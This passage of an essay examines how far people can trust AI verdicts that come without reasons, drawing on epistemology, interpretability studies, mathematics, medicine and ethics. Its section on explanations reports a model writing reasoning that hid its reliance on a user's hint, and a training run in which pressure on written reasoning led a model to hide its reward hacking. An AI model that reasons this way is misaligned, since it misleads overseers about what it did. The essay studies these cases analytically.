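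Knowing how engineers trained a network doesn't settle how it reaches its answers. In Leela, training on the results of search produced something like a short search inside the network, not just a large store of associations. These studies did not examine the 2024 transformer, which may work differently. Leela's look-ahead also doesn't always determine its move. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) examines puzzles on which processing inside the network favours another move over the correct one, and argues that learned expectations about which moves are usually good can override look-ahead that is working normally.

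With these methods, Lindsey and colleagues got a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their published examples from the successes. Still, the studies show that a direct answer can come from several hidden steps, a learned summary of many cases, a shortcut, or a mixture of these. The user sees the same word whichever process produced it, and a correct answer doesn't rule out a shortcut, because the shortcut in the Dallas case also gives the right answer.

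### The model's explanation and its computation

Asking a model how it reached an answer is not a reliable way to find out. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had correctly added 36 and 59 to get 95, its explanation was that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. Inside the network, they found one group of features that estimated the sum as near 92, and another that used a memorised table to establish that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Together these gave 95. They found no sign of the carrying method.

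"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" suggests that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, but learned to add separately, through whatever adjustments made its answers more accurate. Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers may have done something similar when they explained their choice of stockings. A false explanation does not show that the answer is bad in either case. The model's sum was right, and its unusual method works.

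Reasoning that a model writes *before* its answer is better evidence, because the answer can depend on it, as the counting problem showed. But it can also leave out what drove the answer. In one test, Claude 3.5 Haiku had to compute the cosine of a large number and multiply it by 5, after the user had mentioned getting 4. The model wrote that the cosine was 0.8, presenting this as the result of an ordinary calculation, but its internal features showed that it had divided the user's 4 by 5.

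Training can make such omissions more common. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) presents Google's approach to safety and security for that model, and *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes a passage from the model's safety card about a training run that put direct pressure on what a model wrote in its reasoning. The run was small and not part of any production model. Google looked for reward hacking, which means scoring well without doing the task as intended. Over the run, talk of hacking fell by 61%, but signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%, and the share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without that pressure, talk of hacking stayed roughly constant. The pressure therefore seems to have taught the model to write less about hacking without making it hack less.

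Some training methods give a model a ready-made form of reasoning to learn from. Molfetta, Kwan and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Search Distillation for Large Language Model Reasoning*, had game programs search for good moves and used software to turn the search records into short written arguments. Each argument compared the chosen move with an alternative, and some included a likely reply. Training on these texts raised a small language model's average score on six mathematics benchmarks from 24.1 to 36.6, so it evidently learned something useful. But a model could also learn to write a convincing comparison of two moves without basing its choice on that comparison. Testing whether the choice depends on the comparison would take experiments like those on the Texas features.

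### How far the likeness to human intuition goes

Anthony and colleagues compare their fast network to human intuition and the tree search to deliberate thinking. They point out that study improves players' intuitions, which then guide further study. A chess master or a doctor might develop this way. As with people, the network's fast response can go wrong when circumstances change, and an explanation given afterwards may not match how the network produced the answer.

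The comparison is weaker when one system does the reasoning and another learns the results. The 2024 chess transformer never carried out the searches it learned from. It is more like a player who has memorised a stronger player's verdicts on thousands of positions than one who has analysed them. Expert iteration comes closer to the human case because the network helps guide the search it later learns from. Even then, the amount of training is very different. Participants in the bat-and-ball studies often needed only three short explanations before their quick answers improved, whereas the transformer learned from 15.3 billion estimates.

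Language models also learn many of their direct answers from text in which people state a conclusion without giving reasons. A model that has read many times that Austin is the capital of Texas has not compressed any reasoning about that fact. Its answer is more like Sally's belief about broccoli, which was as good as the newspaper she got it from. The model adds the step from Dallas to Texas to Austin, so a single answer of "Austin" can depend on both borrowed information and hidden inference.

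Whether such cases support the compression view's claim about justification depends on what counts as reasoning. On Boghossian's account, a tree search is not an inference, because the program doesn't take its simulations to support a move. The fast network then couldn't inherit justification from the search, however well it played. A reliabilist would instead judge the network's justification by its reliability, which game results measure very well.

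The independent-source view is harder to extend to machines. Huemer's principle applies when something seems true to someone, and a high probability for the word "Austin" is not by itself a seeming. The experiments described here don't show that language models have states in which things appear true to them. Sosa's version requires a competence to tell truth from falsehood, which a model could have, but it also requires an attraction to assent that is based on understanding. A user who finds the answer obviously right does have a seeming, but it may be due more to how confidently the answer is worded than to anything that happened inside the model.

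## How to assess an AI verdict that comes without reasons

Suppose a program reads a newborn's chart and displays "sepsis likely" without any reasons, and a doctor has to decide whether to start antibiotics. The questions she should ask about the verdict depend on what she thinks justifies a judgement.

On the compression view, she should ask what the verdict summarises. It summarises earlier infants' cases if engineers trained the program on infants whose blood tests had given a definite diagnosis, but it summarises doctors' opinions, including their mistakes, if they trained it on diagnoses that doctors wrote down before the tests came back. She would also want to know whether anyone can recover the reasons behind the verdict, as interviewers did with the neonatal nurses. Researchers can sometimes do this for a neural network by tracing its hidden steps, but most attempts still fail.

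A reliabilist would ask how often the program is right about infants like this one, but it is hard to decide which infants count as like this one. Suppose nine in ten of its alarms are correct overall, but only half of its alarms about premature infants are. If this infant is premature, the lower figure is the relevant one. A doctor who knew no figure would be rather like Truetemp with his implanted thermometer, except that she knows where the verdict came from and can look up the program's record.

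The independent-source view starts from how things seem to someone, and there is no good evidence that anything seems true to the program. The doctor may look at the infant again and find that he now looks ill to her, but the verdict on the screen may have caused that impression. Apart from that impression, she has only the verdict, which is either testimony or an instrument reading. Some philosophers hold that a listener may believe a speaker unless there is reason for doubt, while others require evidence that the speaker is reliable. Trust without such evidence is easier to defend when the speaker is human, because a listener can question a person, and a person can lose their reputation by being wrong. The program is more like Pryor's fuel gauge, whose reading justifies a belief only if the driver has some reason to think that the gauge works.

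All three views therefore give the doctor reason to look for a track record. How much that helps depends on whether anyone can find out which past verdicts were right, which varies greatly between mathematics, medicine and ethics.

### Mathematics: Ramanujan's letters and OpenAI's manuscripts

In January 1913 Srinivasa Ramanujan, a clerk in Madras, sent the Cambridge mathematician G. H. Hardy pages of theorems with almost no proofs. Hardy at first suspected a fraud. According to the Institute of Mathematical Sciences in Chennai, he then asked himself whether a fraud of genius was more likely than an unknown mathematician of genius. An account from the University of St Andrews quotes him as concluding that the strangest theorems "must be true" because nobody would have had the imagination to invent them. This argument is about the source of the theorems, and it would support any formula on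 the page equally well.

Hardy's reply to Ramanujan, which appears in the University of St Andrews' *8th February*, asked for proofs and sorted the results into those already known or easily derived, those that were new and curious, and those that seemed new and important. The known results let Hardy test Ramanujan's reliability. He and his colleague J. E. Littlewood could prove some of the other claims and disprove some, according to the University of Cambridge's *The man who taught infinity*.

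Ramanujan himself asked for a test of this kind. "Verify the results I give," he wrote in February, adding that if they agreed with Hardy's own, Hardy should grant that there was some truth in his method. He had just mentioned that on his theory 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + … equals −1/12, and he expected Hardy to point him to the lunatic asylum. (Mathematicians now have a standard sense in which the equation is correct.)

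Ramanujan left notebooks containing 3,000 to 4,000 theorems without proofs, according to the mathematician Bruce Berndt, who went through all of them, in the University of Illinois' *Proving the Claims Made by Ramanujan in His Notebooks*. A forum answer, *Percentage of Ramanujan's conjectures that were proven correct* (2019), uses an interview with Berndt to put the share of correct results above 99.7%. The figure is rough because Berndt says he did not count the serious mistakes.

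But Ramanujan's success rate depended heavily on the subject. In the obituary *Srinivasa Ramanujan, 1887–1920*, Hardy calls his Indian work on prime numbers "definitely wrong". Ramanujan had written that his formula for the number of primes below a given number had a negligible error. It captured the main trend, but the error was much larger than he supposed. He also considered these results his most important, so readers could not have spotted the problem from his confidence or his general record. But Hardy found gaps when he saw the argument, and wrote that it was "no wonder that the result is wrong" in a letter that IMSc reproduces.

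Hardy thought that Ramanujan reached all his results by "mingled argument, intuition, and induction", and could give no coherent account of the process. The induction was from numerical examples. For instance, the number 4 can be written as a sum of positive whole numbers in five ways (4, 3+1, 2+2, 2+1+1 and 1+1+1+1), 9 in 30 ways and 14 in 135. Ramanujan noticed that, starting with the count for 4, every fifth count is a multiple of 5, and later proved it. Even his remark about the taxi numbered 1729 probably owed something to memory, since the two sums of cubes that equal 1729 appear in one of his earlier notebooks. A compression theorist can explain many of his successes by induction and memory. They can also explain his failure with primes, because numerical evidence about primes can mislead over a very large range of numbers. A well-known estimate of how many primes lie below a given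 number is too high everywhere anyone has checked, yet Littlewood proved in 1914 that it is sometimes too low.

Most readers can't follow the arguments in the 722 manuscripts that OpenAI posted on 6 October 2026, so for them the manuscripts are close to bare verdicts. Even professionals can't verify every result they use, a problem that the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) calls a "trust bottleneck". OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced the manuscripts together with many proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check mathematics, and ten summaries of the model's reasoning.

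If you can check a verdict well, its origin hardly matters. When a stranger says that 8,051 is not a prime number, you may wonder how he knows, but if he adds that it is 83 × 97, you can do the multiplication instead of relying on him. Lean makes the same kind of check possible for proofs too long to verify comfortably by hand. About 45% of the OpenAI papers came with Lean code, but the papers that OpenAI soon withdrew did not. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that two others depended on. Chen's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors* (2026) notes that OpenAI had warned readers about such errors in the results without Lean proofs.

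A reader still has to know what the computer checked. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false. The theorem says that *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* never equals *cⁿ* when *n* is at least 3 and *a*, *b* and *c* are positive whole numbers. The false version allows any natural numbers, which in Lean include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean would accept this version as a well-formed statement but wouldn't accept a proof of it. The more practical risk is a correct proof of a different statement. Of 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, the post counts around 38 where the code doesn't state the paper's main result, and adds that OpenAI never claimed it did. For one paper on a problem open since 1960, the code proves a corollary.

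The same distinction applies to OpenAI's disproof of the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture in December 2026. The conjecture implies that no space can match the four-dimensional sphere in overall shape but differ from it in smooth structure. Lean accepted a proof that one such space exists, which is enough to refute the conjecture. According to GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026), the six manuscripts also include the result that there are infinitely many. A reader who wants to rely on this second result has to ask separately what supports it.

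The success rate and the number of failures matter only when Lean hasn't checked the proof. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems, of which the release covers 372. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model solves 340 of 4,000 problems and writes a convincing but wrong proof for one in a hundred of the other 3,660. About 37 of the 377 results would then be false, or one in ten, even though the model rarely produces a convincing mistake. Willison (2026), in *1st August 2026*, complained that an earlier OpenAI release of ten proofs didn't reveal how many problems the model had tried without success.

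### Medicine: accuracy without explanation

Doctors usually find out whether a diagnosis was right, but later and with less certainty than someone who multiplies 83 by 97. In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London argued that hospitals should carefully test the accuracy of AI programs rather than insist on explanations. *“Just” accuracy* quotes his remark that "atheoretic, associationist, and opaque" decisions are commonplace in medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and nobody fully understands why lithium steadies people's moods. *Diffused responsibility* applies London's argument to a "digital tumour board", which advises on cancer treatment. If the system is accurate enough, doctors and patients may not need to know how it reaches its conclusions.

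London also thinks that a preference for explanations can hurt patients. In the 1980s, for example, doctors gave heart attack survivors drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats, which often come before sudden death. The drugs suppressed the irregular heartbeats, but in a trial reported in 1989, patients taking either of two such drugs died at more than twice the rate of patients taking a placebo. The treatment was killing people even though doctors could explain why it should work. Rejecting an accurate program because it gives no explanation may also do harm. *The impact of artificial intelligence on the person-centred, doctor-patient relationship* cites Ho's argument that uncritically deferring to doctors over unexplained tools that outperform them may cause preventable illness.

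Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma argued on reliabilist grounds in 2021 that a doctor is justified in believing a program's result if the program is a reliable process, even if nobody can follow its workings. Their signs of reliability are tests of the program against known results, its accuracy when conditions change, its history of successes and failures, and the expert knowledge behind its design. They add that a justified belief doesn't by itself justify treating someone. For example, a patient may reasonably refuse an operation even if the program correctly predicts that it would extend their life.

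The best-known warning against relying on accuracy comes from models that predicted which pneumonia patients would die. Rich Caruana and colleagues described in 2015 how such models learned that patients with asthma were at lower risk. This was true in the hospital records because doctors had sent asthma patients straight to intensive care, where they did well. A hospital that used the prediction to decide whom to send home would have endangered some of its most vulnerable patients. The researchers could see the problem because they had built a model whose rules doctors could read, and it was about as accurate as less readable ones. *Putting explainable AI in context* reports Cynthia Rudin's view that an interpretable program could in principle replace any inexplicable one, which this case supports. London replies that interpretable models often take far longer to train.

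London can also say that nobody had tested the right thing. Accuracy on old records shows how well a program predicts what happened under the old treatment, but a hospital needs to know what will happen once doctors act on the program's predictions. A trial would show that, but it would have revealed the asthma problem through patients' deaths, whereas a doctor could find it in an afternoon by reading the rules. An explanation is therefore worth having because it can help find faults before they harm patients, even if London is right that it can't replace testing.

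The Swedish MASAI trial of breast screening is a trial of the right kind. It randomly assigned more than 100,000 women either to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each X-ray, or to screening supported by an AI program. The program marked suspicious areas and gave each X-ray a risk score, without reasons. The score determined whether one or two radiologists read the X-ray. In 2025 the researchers reported that screening found 338 cancers with AI support and 262 without, and that radiologists did 44% fewer readings with AI support. The extra cancers could have been harmless, so the researchers also counted cancers that came to light between screenings. In 2026 they reported 1.55 of these per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the standard group. The difference could be due to chance, but the trial only had to show that AI support was no worse.

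This is the sort of evidence London asks for. It covers one program, used with experienced radiologists in Sweden, so a hospital with different machines or patients would need to check that the result holds there. The clinician who applied her sense of what a positive test means in a screening clinic failed to make that kind of check.

Two other arguments for explanation don't depend on accuracy, and the first is about trust. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* quotes a writer who asks how people can trust their lives to decisions "whose pathways are unknown and impenetrable". This is doubtful as a prediction about patients and doctors, since *Application of Artificial Intelligence in Cancer* concludes that explanations may raise clinicians' trust, lower it or leave it unchanged. Even where explanations raise trust, that helps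 only if the program is trustworthy.

The argument from fairness seems better. *“Just” accuracy* argues that procedural fairness demands an explanation when an AI system helps to allocate scarce medical resources. If a patient loses a place in intensive care to someone else and nobody can tell her why, she can't point out a mistake in her record or object to the standard. She therefore has a complaint, even if the system's error rate is low. But her complaint is that she didn't get a fair hearing, and the hospital may still be justified in believing that the other patient was more likely to benefit.

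### Ethics: Delphi and moral testimony

Liwei Jiang and colleagues built Delphi to predict the moral judgements of people in the United States. They collected about 1.7 million examples of everyday judgements, many about situations from advice columns and internet forums, and trained a language model on them. Users could type in an act and get a short verdict. According to Delphi, killing a bear is wrong, killing a bear to save your child is okay, and exploding a nuclear bomb to save your child is wrong. People who were asked to assess its verdicts on new cases accepted more than nine in ten.

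After the researchers put Delphi online in 2021, users soon got it to approve of genocide if it made everybody happy. The pleasant ending seems to have affected the verdict more than the genocide did. In the study's 2025 published version, Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that Delphi has limited awareness of other cultures and is prone to pervasive biases. They also tested a hybrid that combined its learned verdicts with explicit principles, an idea they took from the philosopher John Rawls.

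Zeerak Talat and colleagues objected to the project itself. They thought it a mistake to present the average of people's opinions about right and wrong as an ethical judgement, since a system trained on those opinions learns only what those people say. The objection is correct about the accuracy figure of "more than nine in ten", which measures agreement with a group of Americans. A similar system trained on the opinions of slave-owners could have scored just as well. Jiang and colleagues can fairly answer that they set out to predict judgements, not to replace them, but many users will read "it's wrong" as a claim about the act.

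The compression view can easily explain Delphi. Its verdicts summarise a known collection of human judgements, and they deserve about as much trust as those judgements do, minus whatever the model lost or distorted. Most of the judgements were themselves intuitive, so an independent-source theorist could say that Delphi passes on other people's evidence. Users rejected the verdict on genocide because it seemed obviously wrong to them. They did not need a theory of what justifies an intuition to do this, and they had nothing better than their own intuitions to check the system against.

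Alison Hills argues that someone who accepts a correct moral verdict may still not understand why it is correct. In her example, Eleanor has always enjoyed eating meat but realises that it raises moral questions. Instead of thinking them through, she asks a reliable friend, who tells her that eating meat is wrong, and she believes it. Hills allows that Eleanor may know that eating meat is wrong. But she lacks moral understanding, which includes being able to explain in her own words why it is wrong and to work out what follows for a slightly different case, such as eating oysters. Hills also thinks people need this understanding to act well for the right reasons.

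Hills's argument gives people a reason to think for themselves when they can, but it doesn't show that Eleanor's belief is unjustified. Paulina Sliwa points out that asking for moral advice is often sensible, for instance when people suspect that their own interests are distorting their judgement. Someone deciding how to divide a parent's estate with a sister might be wise to ask an outsider.

Sarah McGrath argues that we can't check an adviser's reliability on disputed moral questions the way we can check a weather forecaster's. We can compare the forecast for tomorrow with tomorrow's weather, and then rely on the forecaster about the day after. To check whether an adviser is reliable about abortion, we would have to compare her answers with the right ones, and if we had those we wouldn't need her. This extends Cummins's point about Galileo's telescope to other people. The problem is less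 serious when the adviser's only advantage is knowing more facts. A model's advice not to boil an octopus alive may be well grounded if it draws on research into octopus pain, and scientists can check that research.

An assessor can still partly test the purely moral part of a verdict. She can change the order of the questions, or describe the same act first as killing one person and then as saving five, and see whether the answer changes. She can also check whether the system treats cases alike when they differ only in someone's race. If the system fails these tests, she has a defeater for its verdict. A system that passes may still be consistently wrong, because these tests, like Sidgwick's conditions, screen out errors without adding support.

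An AI's verdicts can be popular without being reliable. In a 2025 study, Danica Dillion and colleagues found that people rated advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o as slightly more moral and trustworthy than advice by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes an ethics column for *The New York Times*. This suggests that people may be quite willing to take moral advice from machines, but it doesn't show that GPT-4o's advice was better unless the readers could already tell good moral advice from bad.

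### When several models agree

An assessor who can't check one model's verdict may ask two more models. Suppose each of the three is right 80% of the time on yes-or-no questions, whether the correct answer is yes or no. Each model is then four times as likely to say "yes" when that is the correct answer as when it isn't. If the odds start even and the models' errors are independent, three answers of "yes" raise the odds to 4 × 4 × 4, or 64 to 1. If all three models are repeating one source, the second and third answers add nothing, and the odds are only 4 to 1.

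Real models will usually fall in between. The table assumes 1,000 questions, half with the answer "yes". On some share of them, all three models repeat a common source that is also right 80% of the time. The assessor can't tell which questions these are. On the rest, the models' errors are independent.

| Share of questions on which the models repeat one source | Unanimous "yes", correct | Unanimous "yes", wrong | Odds that "yes" is right |
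|---|---|---|---|
| None | 256 | 4 | 64 to 1 |
| One in ten | 270 | 14 | about 20 to 1 |
| Half | 328 | 52 | about 6 to 1 |
| All | 400 | 100 | 4 to 1 |

If models copy from a common source on only one question in ten, the odds that their shared answer is right fall by more than two-thirds. Independent models rarely make the same mistake, so the mistakes they copy soon outnumber those they share by chance.

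There is evidence that language models share mistakes. Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 of them in 2025 and found that, on one set of multiple-choice tests, when two models were both wrong, they had picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If they had picked at random among the three wrong options, they would have matched a third of the time. The more accurate models had especially similar errors, even when different companies had built them. This isn't surprising, since the models learn from much of the same text, but it means that an assessor can't get independent opinions simply by switching to another company's model. The three withdrawn mathematics papers are a smaller example, since the same sign error invalidated all of them.

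A human check on an AI's verdict can lose its independence too. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies that doctors at four Polish centres performed without AI, before and after the centres introduced an AI system for detecting growths. The doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before the introduction and in 22.4% after. Other changes at the centres might explain the fall. But if the doctors had come to rely on the system, their agreement with it was weaker evidence that it was right than it had been before.

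### Reasons supplied after the verdict

The doctor with "sepsis likely" on her screen could ask the program to explain the verdict, and a language model will almost always produce an explanation. The explanation can serve as a report of how the model reached the verdict or as an argument for the verdict, and each needs a different test.

An AI's explanation of its own verdict deserves little trust as a report of how it reached that verdict. Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 correctly but gave a false account of how it did so, and people also explain their own choices wrongly. Heat maps, which mark the parts of an image that supposedly led to a program's verdict, have similar problems. In 2018 Julius Adebayo and colleagues scrambled the learned settings of image-recognition networks and found that some widely used kinds of map hardly changed, so those maps can't be showing what the networks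 had learned.

A justification can be an excellent argument for a verdict even if it played no part in producing that verdict. Later mathematicians' proofs of Ramanujan's theorems are valid whether or not he had thought of the same proofs. A doctor who reads "the heart rate has become less variable since midnight" can check this on the monitor. If the claim is true, it is evidence of infection whether or not it influenced the program.

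How much a justification supports a verdict depends on how much harder it is to write a convincing one for a wrong verdict than for a right one. Say a model can write a justification that satisfies an expert for 90% of its correct verdicts and 30% of its wrong ones. A justification that satisfies the expert then triples the odds that the verdict is right. If the same model can satisfy an ordinary reader for 90% of its correct verdicts and 85% of its wrong ones, a justification that satisfies that reader raises the odds by only about 6%. A fluent writer can make the percentage for wrong verdicts very high. In mathematics, a proof checker keeps it close to zero, but in ethics, where able people have defended almost everything, it may be high even for experts.

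Experiments suggest that bad AI advice can mislead doctors much as it misleads ordinary readers. In 2023 Sarah Jabbour and colleagues asked 457 clinicians to diagnose patients with breathing failure. Advice from a deliberately biased AI model lowered their accuracy by 11 percentage points, from 73%. When the model also showed heat maps, which should have revealed its reliance on irrelevant features, accuracy still fell by 9 points. In a 2025 trial by Ihsan Qazi and colleagues, 44 doctors who had been through AI training diagnosed written cases with advice from a language model. Those given advice with planted errors scored about 73%, against 85% for those given sound advice.

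An assessor can test a model's justification by asking for one that supports the opposite verdict. If the model can produce an equally good argument that an infant with suspected sepsis is healthy, its argument for sepsis adds nothing beyond any facts in it that she can check.

### Questions for an assessor

*Ethics of AI in Radiology* takes from the statistician David Spiegelhalter two questions about whether an algorithm is trustworthy, namely whether one could explain how it works in general and how it reached its conclusion in a particular case. For a bare verdict the answer to the second is no, at least to begin with. An assessor can still ask these questions:

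1. **Can anyone check the answer itself?** If so, its origin hardly matters, as with 83 × 97. She should make sure that the check covered the claim she wants to rely on, since a Lean file may prove only a corollary.
2. **How often is the system right about this kind of question?** Ramanujan's overall record gave no warning about his work on primes. For a skill learned from experience, she should also ask whether the cues were regular and the feedback adequate, as Kahneman and Klein require.
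3. **What counted as being right?** Delphi's score measured agreement with Americans, and the pneumonia models correctly predicted deaths under a treatment that their own use might have ended.
4. **What did the system learn from, and does this case resemble it?** On the compression view, a verdict can't be better founded than its source. This is the most useful question when there is no track record.
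5. **How many failures did the developer leave out?** Even a low rate of convincing mistakes can fill a collection with them if the system attempted thousands of problems.
6. **Could the sources that agree have made the same mistake?** If they could, she should count them as little more than one.
7. **Could the system have defended the opposite verdict equally well?** If it could, she should ignore how persuasive the justification is and check the facts in it.
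8. **Does anyone need more than a true answer?** A patient who loses a hospital bed needs grounds she can contest, and Eleanor needs to understand why eating meat is wrong if she is to decide about oysters.
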